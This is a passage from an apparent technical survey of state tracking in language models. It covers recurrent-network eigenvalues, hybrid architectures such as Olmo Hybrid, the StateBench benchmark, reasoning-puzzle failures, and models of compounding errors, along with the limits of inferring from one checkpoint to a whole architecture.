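The old matrix turns (3, 5) into (4, 4), which loses the order, while the new one swaps the entries to give (5, 3). A single layer with the new matrix can therefore track the cups if every move is a swap. If a move can rearrange all five cups in any way, it can take up to four swaps, so one layer would need a product of up to four such matrices per move.

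They trained models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on 40 to 256. In the table, 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect, and each score is the best of three runs:

| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | not applicable | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
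| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| sLSTM, a non-linear recurrent network | not applicable | 1.000 | 0.787 |

The models in each pair differ only in eigenvalue range, so the parity results are strong evidence that the range matters. Comparisons between different designs are less reliable. For example, earlier work reported a perfect score of 1.00 for the sLSTM on this arithmetic task, but Grazzi and colleagues could not reproduce it.

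The cup experiments also matched the theory. On sequences of swaps, the new DeltaNet learned the task fully with one layer, while the old one with five layers generalised only slightly beyond the training length of 32. With arbitrary rearrangements, no model got whole sequences of 30 moves right. When each rearrangement took up four tokens, giving the network four steps to carry it out, the new DeltaNet with five layers stayed accurate up to about 50 rearrangements.

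### How rounding can produce parity

Petty and colleagues found that the theorem depends on exact multiplication. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes a DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues that computes parity because of rounding errors. Networks of this kind had unexpectedly succeeded at self-referential updates on the paper's benchmark, StateBench.

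In the example, every number is a multiple of $1/25$, and the computer rounds each product to the nearest multiple. With $k = (-3, 4)/5$ and $\beta = 1$, the matrix is

$$A = I - kk^\top = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix} 16 & 12 \\ 12 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 0 and 1. In units of $1/25$, the state starts at (9, 8). The network multiplies it by $A$ each time it reads a 1:

| Old state | New entry | First product | Second product | Sum |
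|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 8) | first | 16 × 9 / 25 = 5.76, rounded to 6 | 12 × 8 / 25 = 3.84, rounded to 4 | 10 |
| (9, 8) | second | 12 × 9 / 25 = 4.32, rounded to 4 | 9 × 8 / 25 = 2.88, rounded to 3 | 7 |
| (10, 7) | first | 16 × 10 / 25 = 6.40, rounded to 6 | 12 × 7 / 25 = 3.36, rounded to 3 | 9 |
| (10, 7) | second | 12 × 10 / 25 = 4.80, rounded to 5 | 9 × 7 / 25 = 2.52, rounded to 3 | 8 |

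Each 1 switches the state between (9, 8) and (10, 7). The difference between its entries is 1 after an even number of ones and 3 after an odd number. For a 0, setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the state unchanged. With exact arithmetic, (9, 8) would become (9.6, 7.2) and stay there.

The example also depends on when the computer rounds. If it added the products before rounding, (10, 7) would give 9.76 and 7.32, which round to 10 and 7, so the state would never return to (9, 8). The example proves that suitable weights exist under one rounding rule, but it doesn't show that trained networks use them. In Grazzi and colleagues' experiments, DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues was close to guessing on parity.

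Petty and colleagues also show that non-negative eigenvalues don't rule out all periodic behaviour, even in exact arithmetic. Suppose a network's state has two entries. When the network reads an a, it adds the second entry to the first, and when it reads a b, it subtracts the first entry from the second. Each step's matrix has 1 as its only eigenvalue, but the sixth power of their product is the identity. The network therefore returns to its starting state after reading "ab" six times, so it can compute whether the number of repetitions is even. DeltaNet's matrices can't take this form, but those of other linear recurrent networks can.

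### Combining attention with recurrence

A recurrent layer stores everything it remembers in a fixed-size state, so it can't reproduce arbitrary details of a long text, while attention can look up any earlier token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that contain both kinds of layer. Their recurrent layers allow negative eigenvalues and use Gated DeltaNet, which adds a factor that lets old information fade.

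They prove that a hybrid can do a task that neither kind of layer can do alone. In "state-based recall", the input is a list of bits, five variables that each hold a position in the list, and a series of swaps between the variables. The answer is the bit that the first variable points to after the swaps. For example, if the bits in positions 0 to 3 are 0, 1, 1, 0, and the first two variables are `a = 3` and `b = 1`, then swapping `a` and `b` makes `a = 1`. The answer is the bit in position 1, which is 1.

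A hybrid can track the variables with its recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention. A transformer alone can't track the variables through arbitrarily many swaps if TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured. A recurrent network alone can't store an arbitrarily long list of bits, whether or not that conjecture is true. Hybrids can also do every task in NC1 if they are given polynomially many padding tokens. The attention layers use Barrington's construction to translate the task into rearrangements of five objects, and the recurrent layers combine them.

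The researchers then trained small models on short pieces of code, including versions without negative eigenvalues. For the two tasks with swaps, training also revealed some intermediate states. The hardest settings gave these results:

| Model | State tracking, 128 updates | Recall, 128 bits | State-based recall, 128 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformer | dropped rapidly with length | near perfect | declined with length |
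| recurrent | near perfect | 67.6% | declined with length |
| recurrent, no negative eigenvalues | 22.3% | 67.2% | weak |
| hybrid | near perfect | 100% | essentially perfect |
| hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 36.3% | 100% | 57.0% |

Guessing gives 20% on state tracking, which has five possible answers, and 50% on the other tasks. Removing negative eigenvalues hurt performance on the tasks that require tracking and hardly affected recall, as the theory predicts. The transformer's failure at 128 updates is harder to interpret, because the TC0 bound doesn't give a length at which a transformer must fail.

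### Olmo Hybrid at seven billion parameters

A test on ordinary text compared Olmo 3 7B, a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, with a modified version called Olmo Hybrid. In three quarters of Olmo 3's layers, attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet and keeps full attention in the rest. During training on up to six trillion tokens, it reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it matched Olmo 3's accuracy with 49% fewer.

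The benchmark scores below are from the end of pretraining and from after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data:

| Benchmark group | Olmo 3, pretraining | Olmo Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Olmo Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
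| multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| general questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

Merrill and colleagues use code as their main example of a task that requires state tracking, but code had the smallest gain of any group after mid-training, and the hybrid was worse at code before mid-training.

The two models also differ in more than their layers. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion. The hybrid's mid-training also used a slightly different data mixture, batches twice as large, and a merger of two separate runs, so the pretraining comparison has fewer confounding differences. On RULER, a test of long texts, the paper reports scores at 64,000 tokens of 85.0 for the hybrid and 70.9 for Olmo 3. However, this version of the hybrid also dropped the transformer's position encoding. When its context was extended by the same method as Olmo 3's,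 the hybrid scored 76.9.

A more controlled study compared models from 60 million to one billion parameters, with the same data and optimiser settings. The researchers fitted the loss $L$ to the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With both exponents fixed at 0.22, $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. If the other terms were equal, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as much data to reach the same loss. When the exponents were also allowed to vary, the intervals were too wide to distinguish the models. The fitted curves predict that transformers will need 1.3 times as many tokens as hybrids at one billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, but the larger figure is an extrapolation far beyond the model sizes in the study.

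### Why expressivity might matter for ordinary text

Few exam questions involve swapping five variables, so the gain on MMLU needs another explanation. Merrill and colleagues build on the "quantization model" of Michaud and colleagues (2023), which treats language modelling as a huge number of separate small tasks, most of them rare and a few common. A model learns a task once it has seen enough relevant tokens, and the overall loss falls smoothly because the model learns the tasks one after another.

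Merrill and colleagues add the assumption that an architecture can't express a share $\varepsilon$ of these tasks. The model can still approximate such a task by memorising common cases, but this may take more examples, more parameters, or both. If an expressible task takes $T$ relevant tokens and an inexpressible one takes $T'$, and learning either reduces the loss by the same amount, then

$$B \propto (1 - \varepsilon)\,T^{\beta} + \varepsilon\,T'^{\beta}$$

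A more expressive architecture has a smaller $\varepsilon$ and so a smaller $B$. If memorising a task also takes extra parameters, an architecture that doesn't need to memorise it can use those parameters for other tasks, including ones that the old architecture could already express.

For illustration, suppose that the hybrid can express every task, and that a task an architecture cannot express takes 100 times as many tokens as one it can. This would account for the measured difference in $B$ if the transformer could not express about 8% of all tasks. Nobody has measured this share in real text. Merrill and colleagues offer the model as a plausible explanation and caution against reading too much into its exact predictions.

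### Other explanations for the gains

The most direct test of this explanation is to remove only the negative eigenvalues. In the small-scale scaling study, Gated DeltaNet hybrids without them did about as well on text as those with them, although the same change had ruined state tracking in the synthetic tasks. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. Grazzi and colleagues had found a similar result in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Allowing negative eigenvalues made predictions on general validation text slightly worse, though it improved DeltaNet's predictions on code and mathematics.

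These results don't rule out an effect of expressivity, because Gated DeltaNet may have other advantages over transformers. Petty and colleagues prove that even with non-negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet can solve every state-tracking problem built only from memory cells that the network can overwrite. A single cell needs only one layer, because the network can replace a row of its state. Transformers can also represent such a cell, but they made occasional errors on it even after extensive training.

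Hybrids with Mamba2 offer another comparison, since Merrill and colleagues place the expressivity of its predecessor, Mamba, within TC0. At one billion parameters, the Mamba2 hybrid scored 0.698 bits per byte on a set of benchmarks (lower is better), compared with 0.682 for the transformer and 0.669 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. This ordering is consistent with the theory, but the designs also differ in other ways. Merrill and colleagues mention more stable training as another possible cause of the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's gains.

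Differences in memory size can also look like differences in expressivity. Older non-linear recurrent networks can track any finite system, yet they are worse language models than Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to the older networks' small states. They designed a non-linear recurrent network whose state is a matrix instead of a vector. It tracked three objects perfectly on sequences longer than those in training, though tracking three objects, unlike tracking five, is within TC0. Hybrids with seven billion parameters that used this network had perplexity, a measure of prediction error, 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than those that used Gated DeltaNet, with recurrent states a third of the size. But the network must process text one step at a time, which slows training, so they also tried replacing just one recurrent layer of an existing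 hybrid. They report a comparable gain in accuracy with little loss of training speed.

*Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) keeps the recurrence linear and runs it beside the transformer instead of between its layers. The recurrence depends only on the input tokens, so the model can compute all its states once, in parallel, and pass them to every attention layer. Mohri proves that this design can solve the S5 word problem. Its states have only 4 to 32 entries, which is enough for the cups because a row needs just five entries.

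## Tests of released language models

Most of the experiments so far used networks trained for a single task. A released model such as Claude or Gemini is trained on general text and code, and people use it for tasks it may never have been trained on. A test of such a model supports a claim about one checkpoint in one setup. StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, makes it easier to connect such claims to the other kinds. The paper tests small networks trained from scratch, open models, and four commercial models released in September 2026.

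### One program at four levels

A StateBench problem gives several variables their starting values, lists a series of assignments and asks for the final values. Petty and colleagues first write each program at the hardest of their four levels, where it mixes swaps between variables with assignments of new constants. They then derive the easier versions by replacing individual lines. Suppose that x is 4, y is 9, and values wrap around at 100. The program swaps x and y with the help of a temporary variable t, which already holds the old value of x:

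| Level | Line for x | Line for y | Final x, y | What a solver has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general finite | x = y | y = t | 9, 4 | follow values from variable to variable |
| soluble | x = x + 5 | y = y + 95 | 9, 4 | add up the changes since the last constant |
| aperiodic | x = 9 | y = 4 | 9, 4 | find the last assignment to each variable |
| r-trivial | x = 4 | y = 9 | 4, 9 | find any assignment to each variable |

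The four versions have the same number of variables and the same number of assignments in the same places, and differ only in the kind of assignment. "Soluble" means "solvable", the property that holds for four cups but not for five. If TC0 and NC1 differ, TC0 therefore includes the soluble level but not the general finite level.

Petty and colleagues prove that, on this assumption, one idealised kind of transformer can do the soluble problems and no harder ones. Its precision grows with $\log n$, and its heads divide their attention equally between all positions with the highest score. Such a transformer handles self-referential updates by counting. For example, if the changes to a variable are 3, 4, 3 and 2, it counts one 2, two 3s and one 4. Working modulo 5, it reduces each count, multiplies it by the size of the change and adds the results to get 12, which is 2 modulo 5. Eight layers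 are enough to do this for a program of any length.

Ordinary soft attention ranks lower. With fixed precision it reaches only the r-trivial level, although adding floating-point numbers from left to right lets it do some aperiodic problems. With extra precision for the sums inside attention, it reaches part of the aperiodic level. Nobody knows whether soft attention with logarithmic precision can do all soluble problems.

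### Small networks trained on the benchmark

In the first test, Petty and colleagues trained networks of 275 million parameters on programs with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. The recurrent networks were Gated DeltaNets, with and without negative eigenvalues:

| Network | r-trivial and aperiodic | Soluble | General finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformer, no position encoding | drops right after the training length | fails beyond the training length | not fully learned even at training lengths |
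| transformer, rotary position encoding | drops at about 10 times the training length | fails beyond the training length | not fully learned even at training lengths |
| recurrent, no negative eigenvalues | perfect | perfect | drops right after the training length |
| recurrent, with negative eigenvalues | perfect | perfect | drops at about 10 times the training length |

Hybrids of attention and recurrence behaved much like their recurrent parts.

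The errors transformers make on long r-trivial programs are the clearest case of a trained model failing at something its architecture can represent. The basic operation for these programs is checking whether a certain symbol has occurred, which a single layer with fixed precision can do at any length. The networks learned the task at training lengths but still made errors on longer programs. They also failed on general finite programs, which is consistent with the TC0 bound, but they did so at no more than 256 assignments, and the bound doesn't rule out success at that length.

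### Open and commercial models

The second test used models pretrained on general text, including Olmo 3 7B and its hybrid counterpart. The models chose each program's final state from five options, so guessing gives 20%. Petty and colleagues wrote every program in six formats, such as code, spreadsheet instructions and descriptions of people moving between rooms, and reported each model's score in its best format. Both 7B models did well on r-trivial programs and reached about 90% on aperiodic ones. On general finite programs, every model scored at chance at every length, including the hybrid, whose recurrent layers can represent all four levels.

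Format made a large difference, as it did in the prompting tests by Kraus and colleagues. Small models were nearly perfect on r-trivial programs written as "magic numbers" hidden in filler text, a style borrowed from the RULER benchmark, but were close to chance when the same programs described spreadsheet cells. Failure in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model can't track state.

The commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had to write out the final values themselves. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic programs. On soluble and general finite programs, their accuracy fell as prompts got longer and was near zero by somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. At about 12 tokens per assignment, the rate in the longest soluble prompts, that range is roughly 800 to 5,300 assignments.

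Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the models' reasoning settings or token budgets, so it is unclear how much the models wrote before answering. The TC0 bound doesn't explain the soluble results whether or not the models wrote a chain of thought. If a model answered at once, the bound applies, but soluble problems are within TC0. If it wrote a chain of thought, the bound doesn't apply, and about one token per assignment would be enough in principle even for general finite programs. The stricter theorems about fixed precision do exclude soluble problems in a single pass, but only when inputs can be arbitrarily long. With 16-bit numbers, fixed precision makes a difference only on inputs far longer than the benchmark's prompts.

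A different property of the programs, sensitivity, fits the results better. Petty and colleagues measured it as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. The median is 0.08 for r-trivial and aperiodic programs, 0.76 for soluble ones and 0.75 for general finite ones. The commercial models' accuracy broke down where sensitivity jumps, between aperiodic and soluble programs, one level below the limit of TC0. This agrees with Hahn and Rofin's work on sensitive functions, although their theorem concerns a single pass. Real code may contain both kinds of program, since many samples in CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, had very high sensitivity and many others very low.

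### Puzzles that defeat reasoning models

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed paper, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave four puzzles to "reasoning" models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before they answer. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, among others, with 25 samples per puzzle size, and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens.

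In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves $n$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

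On every puzzle, accuracy fell to near zero beyond some size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With eight or more disks, which takes at least 255 moves, the solutions in its reasoning were almost never right. But it also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web and therefore in training data. If so, the number of moves is a poor predictor of whether a model will fail.

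The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although most were far below their token limit. When the prompt contained an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have "fundamental" limitations in following logical steps.

The theorems about a single pass don't predict this collapse. A simple rule solves the Tower of Hanoi. The smallest disk moves one peg in a fixed direction on every second turn, and each turn in between uses the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each step depends only on where the disks are now, so a chain of thought can carry out the rule one move at a time.

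### Replies to the puzzle study

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the collapse mainly to the experiment's design. Some of his objections are stronger than others.

The most damaging objection to the study is that it counted failures on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, because a boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across. Those data points are invalid, but this doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs.

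Lawsen also argued that models run into output limits on the Tower of Hanoi. An earlier version of his comment assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. At about ten tokens per move, a single list for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. Lawsen accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggested that models end their answers early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

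Some failures probably do come from stopping early, but that doesn't explain illegal moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up on two of the puzzles, reports that the original failures beyond about eight disks included broken rules and repeated states. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark of generated reasoning problems, gives a clear example from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model without extended reasoning. The model solved a seven-disk puzzle correctly up to move 22, made an illegal move at 23, and produced invalid moves for another 40 steps. Its answer ended at move 63 with the claim that the puzzle was solved, although the solution takes 127 moves.

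For a third objection, Lawsen changed the task and asked several models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They succeeded with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he acknowledged that he had run too few trials for a reliable figure. The result shows that the models can express the recursive solution, which appears in many programming textbooks. A computer then carries out all 32,767 moves, so the test doesn't show whether a model can carry them out itself. Shojaee and colleagues had tested that ability, so the two results are compatible.

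### A claimed ceiling on reasoning depth

Some researchers treat such failures as a property of the architecture. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested 12 models on puzzles that require rearranging 8, 12 or 16 objects into a target order by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Accuracy fell below 50% at depths between 19 and 31, depending on the model, and Guo and colleagues call this point the deterministic horizon.

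On puzzles deeper than 20, the models solved 17% to 42% with a chain of thought and 76% to 94% with access to a search program. Giving them the optimal depth raised accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points, and encouraging longer reasoning raised it by about 1 point. Guo and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 optimal solutions, which improved its accuracy on deep puzzles by 0.9 points. They take this as support for an "architectural ceiling".

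Their explanation is that errors become more likely as a chain grows. They model the error at step $d$ as $\epsilon_0 + \gamma d/L_{\text{eff}}$, where $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which attention can still pick out earlier states. The probability of a chain of $m$ steps without errors is then at most

$$\exp\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

For GPT-4o, they set the error at 2% plus 0.1% for every step already taken. The table compares this formula with a constant error rate chosen to give 50% at depth 22:

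| Depth | GPT-4o, measured | Rising error | Constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 77% | 73% |
| 30 | 34% | 34% | 39% |
| 50 | about 10% | 10% | 21% |

The formula with rising errors fits better, but Guo and colleagues estimated its parameters from the same accuracy curve, so the fit doesn't show what causes the errors. They measured attention in open models and found that it spreads out as a chain grows, but they calculate that this accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors needed to fit the curve. The rest would have to come from weakening attention to the relevant tokens, which they did not measure independently.

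The paper also contains a theorem that limits how many states a layer of attention can distinguish. Rough estimates for GPT-4o put the limit at about $2^{18{,}425}$ states, or 18,425 bits. Specifying an arrangement of 16 objects takes about 44 bits, hundreds of times fewer. Guo and colleagues say that the task does not reach the limit, and that deriving the rising error rate from the theorem is an open problem.

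The remaining evidence for a ceiling is the training experiment, which used one 8-billion-parameter model and one modest set of examples. A different training method might do better. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that they ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so those models' horizons are lower bounds. They also fitted a rule in which the horizon grows with the square root of a model's width, but they had only four models, and a rule based on the number of parameters fits at least as well.

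Results from earlier sections are evidence against a general limit near 30 steps. Li and colleagues trained Pythia models that tracked five objects through about 100 moves in a single pass, though these models were given the moves, whereas Guo and colleagues' models had to choose them. Brösamle and Eckstein's 12-layer transformer chose its own steps and, with the help of summaries, solved Sudoku puzzles whose chains were millions of tokens long. Unlike the released models, the models in both studies were trained specifically for their tasks.

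A thesis with the same main title, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), makes a stronger claim. It describes the horizon as an architectural upper bound and presents the range of 19 to 31 in a part called "What Models Cannot Compute". But the bound has an unspecified constant factor, and the range comes from fitting 12 models, so the thesis does not prove that 31 steps is the most a transformer can do.

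### Small errors that add up

A simpler explanation is that every step carries a small risk of error and, as with the chains of thought discussed earlier, the risks add up. Long answers would then usually be wrong even if the architecture can do each step perfectly and the model has learned the right procedure.

This could account for the pattern on StateBench. In an aperiodic program, a mistake disappears when the next assignment overwrites the variable, but in a soluble program, a wrong sum carries over into every later sum until a constant replaces it. If a model made an error on one in 1,000 assignments, it would get through about 45% of 800-assignment programs and about 0.5% of 5,300-assignment programs without an error. The commercial models failed in about this range, though Petty and colleagues did not measure errors per step.

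Compounding errors also make the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi look more sudden than it is, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the data well. If a model solves 95% of five-disk puzzles and each move has the same independent chance of failure, it should solve the following shares of larger ones:

| Disks | Moves | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
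| 5 | 31 | 95% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 18% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.1% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke down much earlier than this.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that assuming independent errors fits poorly, and proposed a different formula. They imagine an ideal transformer that does a task perfectly and a real one whose effective parameters are slightly off. At each output token, the difference between the two produces an error vector. The token is wrong if this vector is longer than some threshold $\tau$.

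To get a formula, they look only at the largest error in a whole answer. They assume that it has $q$ independent components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. Because similar tokens push the attention weights in the same direction, errors add up instead of cancelling, so the standard deviation of each component grows in proportion to the length $c$ of the task. The answer is right if the squares of the components add up to less than $\tau^2$, which has probability

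$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\ \gamma\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function, $\Gamma$ is the complete one, and $r$ measures the noise relative to the threshold. For $q = 2$ the formula simplifies to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. The table compares this case with independent errors, with both set to 50% at length 100:

| Length | Raju and Netrapalli, $q = 2$ | Independent errors |
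|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100.0% | 84% |
| 50 | 94% | 71% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 16% | 25% |
| 400 | 4% | 6% |

Accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops quickly. Nothing in the mechanism changes at the point where accuracy falls, but a tester might mistake the drop for a hard limit.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning switched on. One task was to reverse a list. Another was to apply a long series of steps of the form $C_{i+1} = A_i C_i + B_i$, which composes many simple functions. The formula fitted most results well, with a separate $r$ and $q$ for each model and prompt. It deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. They attribute this to other effects that disappeared when they modified the problem.

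Raju and Netrapalli offer the formula as an alternative to a "collapse of reasoning" and to the suggestion in *Faith and Fate* that transformers can't express compositions. However, a good fit doesn't confirm the mechanism. A version in which errors partly cancel, so that the spread grows only with the square root of the length, fits about equally well with larger values of $q$. They prefer the other version because its $q$ is easier to interpret.

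Raju and Netrapalli's account, like that of Guo and colleagues, predicts that accuracy falls faster than it would with a constant error rate, so the shape of the curve can't show which account is right. The two accounts differ on what could be improved. Raju and Netrapalli assume that weights that produce no errors exist, given enough precision and enough intermediate tokens, so better training could reduce $r$. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash on their tasks, which shows that the length at which accuracy drops can differ a great deal between released models.

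### A bound that gives numbers for particular models

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that, unlike the TC0 bound, predicts the length at which a given model must fail, though for a different task. The paper calls a sequence accessible if some prompt makes the model produce it when the model always picks the most likely next token. The prompt may consist of any $m$ vectors, including ones that match no real token.

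The proof is a counting argument. Suppose that each vector has $d$ entries between $-r$ and $r$, and that the model can't distinguish values closer together than $\varepsilon$. It then can't tell apart more than $(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}$ prompts, and each prompt leads to only one output. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens there are $|V|^n$ sequences of length $n$, so some of them are inaccessible if

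$$n > m \cdot \frac{d\,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln |V|}$$

For example, a vector of 1,024 entries, each with 1,024 distinguishable values, holds 10,240 bits. If the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, each output token takes 16 bits to specify, so one prompt vector can specify at most 640 tokens of arbitrary text. Beyond that length, the largest share of possible sequences that prompt vectors could produce falls by a factor of 65,536 with each token.

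Meyer and colleagues tested this with cramming, a method Kuratov and colleagues introduced in 2025. They froze a model's weights and used gradient descent to search for prompt vectors that make it reproduce a given text exactly. They tested models from the Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with between 160 million and 3 billion parameters. For each number of prompt vectors from one to five, the success rate was high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the model they report in most detail, the length at which success dropped grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. This length was greater for passages from books than for random strings, probably because the model can predict part of a natural text without help from the prompt.

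The bound was higher than the measured lengths by the factors below. The refined version takes account of how the model's internal vectors are actually distributed and how much room each next token has among them:

| Model | Basic bound ÷ measured length | Refined bound ÷ measured length |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Pythia 1B | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 14.1 | 7.9 |
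| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 11.5 | 8.8 |

This theorem matches measurements unusually closely for a result about transformers. Part of the gap may exist because the gradient descent search can miss a prompt that would have worked. The refined figures are less certain than the theorem because they also depend on estimates from sampled data.

But the bound has little bearing on the failures in the rest of this section. It limits how much text a short prompt can specify, and a similar counting argument applies to any deterministic program. In the Tower of Hanoi or on StateBench, the model has to produce one particular answer, which may be accessible even if other sequences are not.

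The conference summary of *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* goes further and presents sudden failures at copying long texts as predictable from a model's design. But the prompt in a copying task contains the whole text, so it is at least as long as the output, and the bound above allows success. Meyer and colleagues therefore rely on a second theorem, which limits the length of accessible sequences for prompts of any length but needs a stronger assumption about precision. With the numbers in the example, this limit is more than $10^{3{,}000}$ tokens. In their experiment, models trained to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens failed abruptly at some longer length within their context window. A limit that large can't explain the abrupt drop, which looks more like another failure of length generalization.

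## What may be inferred from one model to an architecture, and back

Some claims in the preceding sections went further than their evidence because the evidence was about a checkpoint and the claim was about an architecture class, or the reverse. The table lists common inferences of this kind. In it, "does the task" means giving the right answer for every input of every length.

| Known | Proposed conclusion | Does it follow? |
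|---|---|---|
| no weights do the task | this checkpoint makes a mistake on some input | yes, in the setup that the proof covers |
| no weights do the task | this checkpoint makes mistakes at length 50 | no |
| no weights do the task in one pass | no model does it with a chain of thought or a tool | no |
| this checkpoint fails | no weights do the task | no |
| every run of one training recipe fails | no weights do the task | no |
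| hand-built weights do the task | this checkpoint does it, or training will find weights that do | no |
| this checkpoint is right on every tested input | this checkpoint does the task | no |
| this checkpoint does the task | some weights do the task | yes |

An impossibility proof covers every checkpoint, but it doesn't establish when a particular checkpoint will start to fail or how often it will make mistakes. A network that tracks the cups correctly for 1,000 moves and guesses after that is consistent with the TC0 bound. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) cautions that theorems proving that every language model must get something wrong need careful interpretation before anyone applies them in practice.

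Language models sometimes miscount the letters in a word, and people mistake this failure for an impossibility. A common explanation is that models receive pieces of words instead of letters, but Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that the pieces still determine the count. If a tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the first piece contains one r and the second contains two. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could store the number of r's in every token and add them up. The split may still make the task harder to learn.

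Repeating the training strengthens the evidence about one recipe, but slowly. If each run of a recipe had a 10% chance of success, 20 runs would all fail about 12% of the time, and 50 runs would all fail about 0.5% of the time.

A construction, such as Chiang and Cholak's parity network, refutes an impossibility claim only for designs with the same position vectors and precision.

Success on a test also supports only limited conclusions. A model that answers 1,000 random questions correctly could still have an error rate of 0.3% on questions of the same kind, and its error rate on other kinds could be much higher. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained to remember one bit looked perfect until the gaps between writes and reads got longer.

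Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using trained transformers to test conjectures in complexity theory. If a transformer learned a problem thought to lie outside TC0 and generalised perfectly to harder instances, they would take that as an empirical hint that the problem is in TC0. This evidence should be treated with caution, because a network can also succeed at every tested length with a method whose depth grows with the logarithm of the length.

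### What "can" holds fixed

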